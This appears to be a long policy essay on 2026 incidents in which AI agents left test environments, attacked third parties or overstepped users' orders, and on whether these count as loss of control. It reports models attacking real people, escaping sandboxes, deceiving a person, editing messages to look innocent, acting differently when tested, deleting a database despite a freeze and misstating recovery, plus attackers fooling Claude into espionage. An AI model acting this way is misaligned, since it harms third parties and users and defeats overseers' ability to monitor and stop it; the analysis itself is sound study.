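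After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every rerun. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 reruns. Such an order is more likely to come from an operator than to appear in a summary, so those 3 attacks may slightly overstate the danger. The 22 reruns in which it obeyed are somewhat reassuring, but they also suggest that the order influenced its behavior more than the harm did.

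Six of the seven models in the experiment, including Mythos 5, often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than any other model for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file.

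These findings agree closely with Anthropic's, although the two inquiries were not fully independent. Järviniemi and colleagues discussed their results with Anthropic during the study, and they work for the institute whose test had gone wrong. But they studied a different incident, altered the evidence in a different way, and had no obvious reason to favor Anthropic's model.

### How often models do this

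Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July is a rate of about 1 in 23,500. We can learn very little from that rate about what a model does once it is connected to the internet. Anthropic chose those runs because Claude could have obtained access in them, and most probably never had a live connection. If only 600 did, the rate among them was 1 in 100, and if only 60 did, it was 1 in 10. Four of the six runs were also attempts at the same exercise and hit the same company, so the six were not separate accidents. The rate from the larger search, seven runs in 481 million or about 1 in 69 million, is even less useful for this purpose because many of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking.

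The British figures are more informative, because UK AISI had allowed internet access throughout. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in 1 of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in their 44. With so few runs, the underlying rate for Mythos 5 could plausibly be anywhere between about 11 and 35 per cent. Even that range assumes that the runs were independent, which was not entirely true, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

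For a larger sample, Anthropic had an AI system repeatedly simulate a misconfigured exercise whose only solution was outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. In a second set of tests, on ordinary programming work, it counted attempts to escape a sandbox.

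| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in programming work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic presents Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 as improvements, and they do improve on Mythos 5. But in the hacking exercise they did no better than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, both of which had attacked real organisations. The evidence of improvement is much stronger for sandbox escapes.

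These percentages don't estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary use. The AI system running the simulation was trying to draw out bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often a deployed model meets an impossible task with an open route around it. The models that did severe harm had also recognised the situation as fake in some way, which makes the 82 per cent hard to compare with the 21 per cent on the real internet. Still, both figures indicate that Mythos 5 behaved unusually badly and that this behaviour did not take thousands of attempts to appear.

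Part of the reason may be a product decision. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks it could not legitimately complete, rewarding it only for accepting failure, and trained another version without those tasks. Staff found the second version more usable, its scores on alignment tests were only slightly worse, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now says that leaving out the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's misalignment, though it has not found a single root cause. In a later experiment, a version with more of this training scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

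Anthropic therefore credits better training for at least some of the improvement in its newer models. UK AISI is less sure, because the newer models may have behaved well when they suspected a test. Models tend to hold back when they decide someone is checking their conduct, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain the good results of a still newer model, Opus 5.5. But a model that decides its target is fake may be willing to attack it, and Anthropic's simulations contained many examples. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has said that it is in a simulation. That advice seems right, because in one incident Mythos 5 said it was in a simulation when it was not.

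The trend also differs between companies. In September, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new model carried out such attacks more often than two of its predecessors.

### Classifying the incidents

The Anthropic incidents were ordinary security failures, because a connection was open that should have been closed and nobody was monitoring it. It is harder to say whether they were also losses of control, because nobody tried to stop the agents. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and Anthropic could have ended any of them immediately if it had known about them. In the terms Chin and colleagues use, the failure was one of sensing, and in the January case it lasted about seven months. Under the stricter definitions, none of the four incidents comes close to a loss of control, and nothing in the published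 accounts suggests damage serious enough to rank them above a deviation on Apollo's scale.

Anthropic's remedies address both halves of its revised verdict. It now asks outside testers to keep hacking exercises off the internet by default, confirm that each exercise has a solution, and monitor runs as they happen. Prompts should forbid internet use instead of stating that the model has no internet access, because a prohibition still applies if the network turns out to be open.

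The British incident is harder to classify. No agent broke out of the sandbox, and UK AISI shut down every run within an hour of the first alert, so it was hardly a failure by the two tests of barriers and stopping. But by then Mythos 5 had made a sustained attempt to deceive a real person, which is worse conduct than anything in the Opus 4.7 runs. The two tests can miss serious misalignment when the agent already has all the access it needs. UK AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

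Reuters, citing The Information, reported on 5 August that a model made by Meta also hacked another company during testing. UK AISI groups this with the other incidents as a case where a system was instructed only to complete a security evaluation. That suggests the model itself chose to attack the company, but it leaves open whether the model defeated a barrier, what signs it had that it had left the test, and how anyone stopped it. Until those details are public, the incident is mainly evidence that the problem extends beyond two developers.

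METR is reviewing both the Anthropic and the British incidents, but it does not appear to have published its findings. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different document for METR, using only that document. METR (2026) has also made an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Its agreement with Anthropic is broader than the one it had with OpenAI because it covers transcripts outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's staff to share confidential information. METR should therefore be able to examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

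## Attacks directed by people, and assistants that overstepped

In the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI, nobody told the agents to attack outsiders. In other attacks in 2025 and 2026, people did give agents that order, and the agents carried out most of the steps themselves. News reports tend to call both kinds of event autonomous AI attacks, but autonomy is different from loss of control. Autonomy is how much a system does without a person directing each step, and control is whether people can still direct, correct or stop it. A crop-spraying drone may cover a whole field by itself and still land when the farmer presses a button. A driver whose brakes fail loses control of a car that has no autonomy.

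### The attack on Taiwan's government

On 12 August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream described an attack on a government in Asia, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. According to the CNN story *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), a system coordinating up to eight AI agents worked for four days in July. The agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 user accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. When one approach failed, they looked for another without waiting for a person. The attack also reached a nuclear safety agency, government suppliers and at least seven energy companies.

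Experts cited in the CNN story believed this was the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies. Dream called it "near-autonomous". CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* adds Dream's point that such a system needs a good deal of human adjustment before it works. Taiwan's digital ministry described an even less autonomous attack, which combined manual operations with AI agents, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026).

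In each of these accounts, people decided to attack. AsiaOne quotes Cris Thomas, of the security company Semgrep, as saying that somebody had to choose the victim and give the agents an objective. In Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, Kevin Surace, who runs the company TokenCore, said that people had also assembled the system and had reportedly persuaded the underlying model that it was running an authorised security test.

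It is less clear who chose the later targets. Tenable, a security company, writes that the agents decided when to expand into new sectors, so they may have picked the energy companies themselves. That would be a loss of control only if the operators had wanted them to stay within the original systems, and nothing published suggests they did. If the agents did choose, they seem to have chosen much as their operators would have. Tenable notes that the sequence of targets fits what Chinese intelligence has sought from Taiwan before, although nobody has confirmed who the attackers were.

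The operators could probably have stopped the agents, since they had built the system and apparently did some of the work by hand. There is no report that they tried and failed. The defenders probably did not cut the attack short, because Tenable dates it to 1–4 July and Taiwan's cybersecurity institute did not begin issuing warnings until 20 July.

Most of what outsiders know about the agents' independence comes from Dream, which found an archive of nearly 1,400 files from the operation but declined to share the data with Reuters. The ministry's statement confirms that an attack with AI agents took place, but it doesn't show how much the agents decided on their own.

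### The espionage campaign of 2025

The evidence about human decisions is better for an earlier campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic considers Chinese state-sponsored used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of break-ins.

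Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and had to approve three later steps: moving from exploration to a break-in, using stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and choosing which data to take. These approvals took little time. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a weakness and prepare an attack, and a person then reviewed the result for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the human review took five to twenty minutes.

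The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is therefore a poor guide to control, because people can do little of the work themselves and still decide whether it continues. Anthropic also estimated the figure largely from the speed and volume of requests to Claude, and the attackers may have done other work that it could not see. The approvals are stronger evidence because they show that people made decisions at the points where the attack became more serious.

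A person who has ten minutes to check four hours of work may approve almost anything, and so have little real control. But these attackers had a practical reason to check carefully, because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as credentials that didn't work. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. By Chin and colleagues' definition, which requires people to achieve their goals reliably, the attackers lacked some control over Claude from the beginning. They could still withhold approval, though, and nothing in Anthropic's report suggests that Claude ever went ahead without it.

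Anthropic could stop Claude too. In the ten days after detecting the campaign, it banned the attackers' accounts as it identified them. The safeguards had failed earlier because the attackers convinced Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Claude acted against its developer's intentions, but because outsiders had deceived it, this was misuse rather than misalignment.

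CyberScoop reports that the attackers in the Taiwan case used open-source models, which people can generally download and run on their own machines. If the operators had lost control of their agents, probably nobody else, including the models' developers, could have switched them off. A loss of control that started this way would be harder to end than one involving a model that only its developer can run, though that doesn't make this attack a loss of control.

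### When a directed attack would become a loss of control

People can lose control of an AI system even when it began by following their orders. Suppose a spy tells a group of AI agents to copy files from one ministry, and they go on to disable a hospital's computers and ignore every order to stop. The spy has both misused AI and lost control of it. Robert Tappan Morris similarly lost control of the worm he released in 1988. An investigator who has found a human culprit should still ask whether that person could have stopped the system.

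Tenable groups attacks like the one on Taiwan with an escape from a sandbox during safety testing. It argues that in both cases AI systems acted beyond the boundaries their operators intended, and that organisations face the same risk from either. This grouping is useful to potential victims, who need strong passwords and up-to-date software in either case. But it is wrong about control, because the agents in the Taiwan attack, as far as anyone has shown, did what their operators wanted. The difference also matters to governments, which can try to deter, sanction or arrest people who direct attacks. Those measures would not have influenced the agents that left OpenAI's sandbox.

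News reports of more autonomous attacks will probably continue, and they need careful reading. In November 2025 Anthropic announced what it believed was the first documented large-scale attack that AI had carried out largely without human intervention. Some experts then called the Taiwan attack the first fully autonomous one on a government. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported another first a year after Anthropic's. People were behind that attack too, and Google's researchers found that such tools trade stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces. These announcements are good evidence that attackers need fewer people for each attack. They would be evidence of lost control only if the attackers had been unable to stop their own tools.

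### A hijacked tool at Binance

AI played a much smaller part in the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) gives the company's account. In June an employee downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. In September a second engineer installed malicious code after interviewing for a job at a company that did not exist. On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two developers who worked on its cryptocurrency wallets. Nine days later they used that access to take the money. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

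Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the attack was new because of the victim's AI, not the attackers'. The other steps, such as the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the reuse of stolen credentials, were old, and Segal said that "None of it required a model". That seems right, since a patient group of people could have carried out those steps ten years earlier, though the attackers may still have used AI for them.

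The attackers chose what to do with the AI tool, and no account suggests that it pursued an aim of its own. Nadella's insider comparison works well for this sort of case, because a company can limit what its AI tools can access without knowing anything about the models' tendencies.

Binance struggled to stop the theft. The attackers emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency in four minutes, and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Suspending withdrawals was not enough, and Binance had to devise new procedures for cancelling the permissions the attackers were using. But by then the attack relied on stolen permissions, and switching off every AI model in the company would have made no obvious difference.

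Anyone who classifies incidents by damage alone could mistake this theft for loss of control. At $6.3 billion, it scores 66 on Stix and colleagues' scale, above their loss-of-control threshold of 62. That threshold is meant for harm caused by an AI system, so an investigator has to establish who acted before applying it.

### The gym and the deleted database

Neither of the next two cases had an attacker. An Australian named Andrew, who worked for a company that sells AI products, wanted a place in a popular morning gym class. He asked OpenClaw, running on Anthropic's Claude, to get him one. OpenClaw is open-source agent software that the attackers in Taiwan had also used. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the agent found a flaw that let it book classes months earlier than the gym allowed. It then removed another member from a waiting list, which Andrew had not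 asked it to do.

According to *澳大利亚出现首例自主网络攻击事件，AI智能体越权破解健身房系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Andrew was fourth on the list and asked the agent whether there was any way to move up. The agent treated his question as an instruction and removed the person in first place, which moved Andrew up only to third. Shocked, he told it to put the person back, but it replied that it couldn't. At his request, it then wrote to the software's supplier to report the flaw.

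Sharma calls this Australia's first known autonomous cyber attack. TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) describes it more precisely as an agent exploiting a live system during a routine task, since nobody had set out to attack anything. It was partly a security failure, because the booking system let one customer cancel another's place. *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security* (Gupta, 2026) says many small businesses have a similar gap. Fixing the gap would have protected the gym's members, but it would not have made the agent answer a question before acting on it.

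The Replit case is less ambiguous because the user had given a clear order. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze, which meant the agent could change nothing without his permission. By his account, it deleted his live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically keep live databases separate from development databases.

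The agent's false statement about the data was probably a mistake rather than an attempt to hide the damage, because the agent had already admitted the deletion and models often make confident mistakes about what software can do. The statement was still dangerous, because a more trusting user might have given up on the data. The mistake is also a reason to be careful with the gym agent's claim that the removal was irreversible, since the gym's staff could presumably have restored the member by hand.

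Both cases are deviations on Apollo's scale and also product faults. Replit accepted this and changed its product. Blame is harder to assign in the gym case, because different suppliers made the agent software, the model and the booking system. 凤凰网 reports that lawyers consider it unsettled who among the suppliers and the user would be liable for such damage. Neither label shows whether people had control, since "deviation" describes the size of the harm and "product fault" suggests who should repair it.

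The two cases differ in how much control the user had. Andrew's wording was loose, and once he objected, the agent did as he asked, except that it could not undo the removal. It behaved badly, but he could still direct it. Lemkin had given a plain order in advance, and the agent broke it. That is a small loss of control under a loose definition, such as a literal reading of the EU code's. One broken order doesn't show how reliable the agent usually was. To judge that, Replit would need to know how often the same thing happened to other customers. Lemkin could stop using the agent at any time, but he learned of the deletion only after it had finished, too late to prevent it.

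Other companies may lack even that power. Tenable cites a survey by the data security company Kiteworks in which 60 per cent of organisations could not quickly terminate a misbehaving agent. At such a company, a small mistake like Replit's could become a longer loss of control even if the model behaved no differently.

Of the seven tests, two do most to separate these cases: who chose the harmful act, and whether people could stop the AI system.

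| Case | Who chose the harmful act? | Could people stop the AI system? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, July 2026 | The attackers chose the victim and the aim; the agents chose many of the steps and perhaps some later targets | Probably, but perhaps only the attackers could | Misuse and a security failure |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | The attackers, who also approved the main steps | Yes: the attackers could withhold approval and Anthropic could ban accounts | Misuse and a security failure |
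| Binance, October 2026 | The attackers, using the victim's AI tool for one step | Stopping the tool would not have stopped the transfers | Security failure with a hijacked tool |
| Gym booking, August 2026 | The agent, in response to a question | Yes, though it could not undo the removal | Deviation, helped by a security flaw |
| Replit, July 2025 | The agent, against a plain order | Yes in principle, but the user found out too late | Deviation, and a small loss of control under loose definitions |

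## The case that loss of control is still remote

No AI system acting by itself has yet done damage on the scale that Stix and colleagues would count as a loss of control, and no developer has reported a system that it could not eventually switch off. Many people conclude from this that the danger is distant and that governments should leave it alone for now.

Those are three separate claims: loss of control has not happened, it is unlikely to happen soon, and governments should not regulate it yet. In *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, Zheng Youde (2026), who directs a centre for intellectual property and competition law at a university in Wuhan, similarly recommends separating what people have observed, how they judge the risk and what they choose to do about it. Zheng warns that none of these can substitute for another.

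As of June 2026, no AI agent was publicly known to have left a test and attacked another company. That record did not reliably predict what would happen in July, and it was misleading even about the past, because a Claude model had broken into an outsider's machine in January without anyone noticing.

Even if loss of control is unlikely soon, it doesn't follow that it should be left alone. People often prepare for things they don't expect, as most householders do when they insure against fire. Whether a rule is worth having depends on how likely the event is, how bad it would be, and how much of a burden the rule would impose. A discussion in 人民日报 (2026), the People's Daily, treated the alignment of superintelligent AI as a long-term challenge, but the AI researcher Zeng Yi still preferred to slow down a little now and make the foundations safe.

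People can also accept that AI systems have already escaped control and still oppose new rules. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, thinks the fears are overblown. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). But one of his reasons for leaving safety to developers, according to Science and Technology Daily's *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (2026), is that a company whose model carried out a destructive cyberattack would face enormous liability. That argument doesn't depend on how often such attacks happen.

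### Every known case has ended

The best-supported claim is that loss of control, in the strict sense, has not yet happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged in February that AI systems were not yet capable of it. Chinese official texts also put it in the future. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, as quoted by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, begins its account of AI slipping beyond human control with the words "In the future" and goes on to describe sudden leaps in intelligence, self-replication and a struggle with people for power. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for better measures "to forestall loss of control". His wording, which appears in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), implies that it has not yet occurred.

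Some writers still held this view after the July break-in. Zheng wrote in September that isolated violations under test conditions cannot directly prove that AI is completely out of control, and still less justify halting all related research and use. Other Chinese writers disagree. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟, 2026), published on the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, opens by saying that something humanity had long worried about has finally happened.

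Those who think control is holding can also point to a faster response. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training had to find out who wrote a blog post. Its search tool found nothing, and Google and Bing refused it access. It then found a hole in its sandbox and connected to another company's chatbot. According to Science and Technology Daily, OpenAI's monitoring raised a top-level alert within 12 minutes, human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, and OpenAI ended the run after two and a half hours. In July, the first halt had taken nearly 12 days. This suggests that a developer that monitors its agents carefully can regain control the same day, at least if the agent isn't trying hard to hide.

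Still, the claim that "every known system was stopped" is weaker than it sounds. Nobody stopped the Claude models in Anthropic's four incidents, which ended because the models ran out of time or text, lost their target or gave up.

The list of known cases also includes only those that somebody noticed. In June an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for health-insurance statistics without permission and opened files that were not public. According to CCTV's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. None of this is evidence that an uncontrolled system is at large, but the absence of any known case partly reflects how well people have been looking.

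The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, gave what seems to me the right answer in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It uses a looser definition of loss of control, which requires only that people be unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. The panel found that halting the July incident does not assure that people can reliably control AI agents, particularly as the agents become more capable and harder to monitor. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as evidence that these systems will remain controllable.

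### How soon it could happen

A year before the Hugging Face break-in, *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), from the Washington think tank Brookings, advised policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent problems. It did not deny that superintelligent AI would be dangerous, but argued that such AI was remote and that there was plenty of time to work on alignment. Superintelligence is usually expected to come from AI systems improving themselves, and the paper saw "not a shred of evidence" that the AI agents of mid-2025 were close to doing AI research at even a technician's level.

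Some of the people most worried about AI agree that self-improvement is what matters. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at over 10 per cent. But Science and Technology Daily reports that he considers the risk from current models low, and fears the superintelligence that self-improvement might produce. On this view, how soon the danger arrives depends heavily on how well AI can do AI research.

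The Brookings evidence on this point is out of date. METR reported in November 2026 that AI models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks, which make up a good part of AI research. The sceptical case now depends on the rest of that research, where two studies found that models still fell short. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions. The researchers who had originally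 worked on the questions rejected both results.

Forecasts also give the sceptic some support. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, experts gave a median date of 2050, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of past predictions, gave 2047.

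I would not rely on either kind of evidence for reassurance about the long term. The panel answered in April and May, before the July incident and the research results above, and it was predicting when AI would reach a certain level of ability, not when people would lose control of it. METR also found that the length of task AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, so a research weakness measured in October could be gone by the following summer. It could also persist, since having good research ideas may be a different skill from finishing long tasks. The research failures are decent evidence that AI research could not run without people in autumn 2026, but weak evidence about 2028.

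Self-improvement isn't the only route to loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could not have redesigned themselves. They had hacking skill, persistence and one another's help, and nobody was watching the network closely enough. A strict loss of control would presumably require more than that, but nobody knows how much more.

Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue on philosophical grounds, in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, that the idea of rogue AI contains a contradiction. If they are right, the danger is remote whatever the forecasts say. Such an AI, they say, would need enough general intelligence to overpower humanity, yet would still carry out a silly order to the letter. A chess program can be that single-minded because it deals with nothing outside the rules of chess. In the real world plans keep going wrong, and a general intelligence would at some point ask whether its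 plan made sense. They also argue that language models can only continue a "plot" that somebody else has started. On this account, the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed how limited AI's generality still is.

This describes those agents rather well, since hundreds of them went on attacking a company for information they no longer needed. But the conclusion is more about the word "rogue" than about the danger. A system that is excellent at breaking into computers but poor at judging whether it should is harder to control for that reason, and it can do harm without general intelligence in Archer and Suhendra's sense. They accept that such systems pose risks.

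### A problem with no track record

Even if loss of control is possible within a few years, regulators could object that they don't know how to regulate it. Insurers can price fire cover because thousands of houses burn every year, and inspectors can require smoke alarms because people have tested them. But there are no past cases of an AI system that nobody could bring back under control, no agreement on what to measure, and no remedy that has been used in a real case.

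Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, contrasts AI with older dangers. Nuclear weapons have a blast yield and fallout, and climate change has measurable indicators. Dong calls AI "a blank canvas", on which nobody can convince everyone else whether the greatest risk is mass unemployment, discrimination, a superintelligent takeover or something people have yet to think of. Dong, who works at Tsinghua University, believes that governments and companies therefore reverse the normal order of regulation, choosing a story about risk first and working out the technical threat afterwards. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) also found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing, where people generally understand it as whatever falls short of control.

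In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) review 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and find the academic case weak too. Risk analysts usually multiply the size of a loss by its probability. These papers took the loss to be all of humanity but could only guess at the probability, and many defined dangerous AI by properties that outsiders cannot observe, such as consciousness. Bareis and colleagues conclude that such futures can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged more or less plausible. They are uneasy about laws based on these futures, and quote a Californian bill on models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", which the governor vetoed in 2024.

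California's later law, SB 53, is a better example for this argument than any these writers offer. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Nobody was reported hurt when AI agents broke out and attacked another company, so a rule written in advance did not cover the first case it might have been expected to cover.

It missed, however, because it made bodily harm the test. Regulators can now use a better one. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, told CCTV in September that there are now real cases to investigate for risks that people used to discuss mainly through scenarios. Bareis and colleagues ran their search in September 2024, so none of the papers they reviewed could have drawn on the events of 2026. China's framework has quickly become more concrete. Version 2.0 described an AI that becomes self-aware, while version 3.0, according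 to Zheng, covers models that acquire resources without authority, bypass safeguards, deceive their testers or break out of isolation. An inspector can check for all of these behaviors without estimating the odds of human extinction.

Safety engineers have long worked on accidents that have not happened yet. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that applies the ideas of the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats loss of control more as a process, sometimes a vicious cycle, than as one decisive moment. On this view, regulators can look for the weaknesses that precede disasters instead of waiting for a record of them. OpenAI had such a weakness on 27 June, when staff traced an alert to the right evaluation and let the evaluation keep running.

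The objection is still partly right. We can't use small escapes by agents that leave obvious traces to estimate how likely a large escape is by an agent that leaves none. No one has tested a remedy against the systems that cause the most worry, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them. This lack of evidence is a good reason not to write detailed rules for superintelligence in 2026, but it doesn't justify having no rules about agents that break into other people's computers.

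### AI as normal technology

The most developed argument that loss of control is still remote is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they don't mean minor. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, and think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" doesn't mean predictable.

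The incidents of 2026 were an awkward test of this view, and Kapoor and Narayanan responded that September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They side with security professionals in calling the incidents "primarily a security story", and believe known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They reject the assumption, which they attribute to the AI safety community, that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself because there is no limit to what it might do. They would rather list the specific things it might do and build a defence against each. They put hacking first, because agents can do it from start to finish without human help. They also want defences against biological risks and military AI.

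Kapoor and Narayanan say that control of AI agents is not a solved problem and that thirty-year-old security methods are not enough. They want research into new ways of controlling more capable agents, work to turn existing techniques into usable tools, and changes inside companies so that staff use them. They expect an extra dollar spent on these efforts to achieve more than one spent on alignment research. They would also make companies liable for what their agents do.

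Their most interesting argument for optimism is that AI is developing continuously, as they had predicted, without a sudden jump to dangerous power. They think the incidents support this. Rogue behaviour became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and "incompetent at hiding their traces", and the public reacted fiercely even to small harms. If that pattern holds, society will get its warnings early, while the harm is still small.

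This argument may hold, but the agents people have caught are bound to be worse at hiding than agents in general, and in the British test one model was already editing its old messages to look innocent. An early warning also helps only if somebody acts on it, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves leave open whether the outcry will change how companies behave.

They openly admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, underestimated how uneven AI progress is and therefore how fast hacking skill could improve, and paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing. The last admission seems to me the most damaging. Their original view was reassuring largely because new technology takes years to spread through an economy, which gives people time to adapt. A model that attacks another company from inside its developer's test environment does so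 before it has spread at all.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply published on the forum LessWrong, points out a gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning. A technology can take effect gradually and still be unlike earlier technologies. AI could spread as slowly as steam power did and still differ from it, because no steam engine ever found a way around its own safety valve. The essay nonetheless accepts that the policies Narayanan and Kapoor recommend may be right, since an abnormal technology in the hands of rivals is a reason to keep building defences. It does not call for a slowdown.

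Resilience depends partly on whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers. John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist, told ABC News that the abilities that let models attack systems also let them analyse threats and build defences. He is right, but defenders need access to the models. During the July attack, Hugging Face could not use the leading American models because the Trump administration had made developers restrict their hacking abilities. Platformer reports that the company used Chinese models instead. Kapoor and Narayanan consider it plausible that better agents will tip the balance towards attackers. They aren't certain, but they think the evidence justifies urgent action.

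The best-known advocates of the normal-technology view say that technical and policy measures against loss-of-control incidents are urgently needed. Anyone who cites them as a reason to do nothing is overlooking what they said after 2025.

### What else needs attention

Lawmakers' time and research money are limited, so if both go to AI that might one day escape control, people whom AI is already harming lose out. Bareis and colleagues mention the power of the largest technology companies, society's dependence on their private infrastructure, and AI-assisted policing of vulnerable groups. Security specialists raise other concerns, including the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal gangs. Researchers at Tsinghua discussed this misuse with Brookings in Munich in February 2026, and 鲁, 肖 and colleagues (2026) devoted a whole report to it, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*.

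This complaint grew louder in the autumn, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI might kill everyone. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, wrote that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public discussion and policy that month, as they seem to do at least once a year. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, argued that the press's interest in doomsday was a distraction from something deadlier, the collapse of the regulators meant to protect the public. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, agreed that AI's harms are multiplying but saw no "digital demon" among them.

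Others think the debate neglects AI's benefits. Zheng cites Daniel Castro, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. Castro complains that policymakers consider the harm AI might do but overlook what society loses when hospitals, schools and factories adopt it late. Zheng also cites a World Trade Organization simulation in which AI raises world output by 12 to 13 per cent by 2040. That result assumes that poorer countries catch up digitally and governments adopt suitable policies, and Zheng doesn't claim that lighter regulation alone would produce it.

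Attention is scarce, but these writers haven't shown that time spent on loss of control was taken from work on fraud or discrimination. There is some evidence that more immediate concerns have instead drawn attention away from loss of control. In The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), a journalist recalls that Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book predicting human extinction from AI, asked in May why so few reporters covered the subject. The journalist kept thinking about the conversation but didn't write about it, because unemployment and the politics of data centres seemed more pressing. Two months later the agents reached Hugging Face. Brookings noted with approval that governments had also turned away from existential risk at their Paris summit in early 2025.

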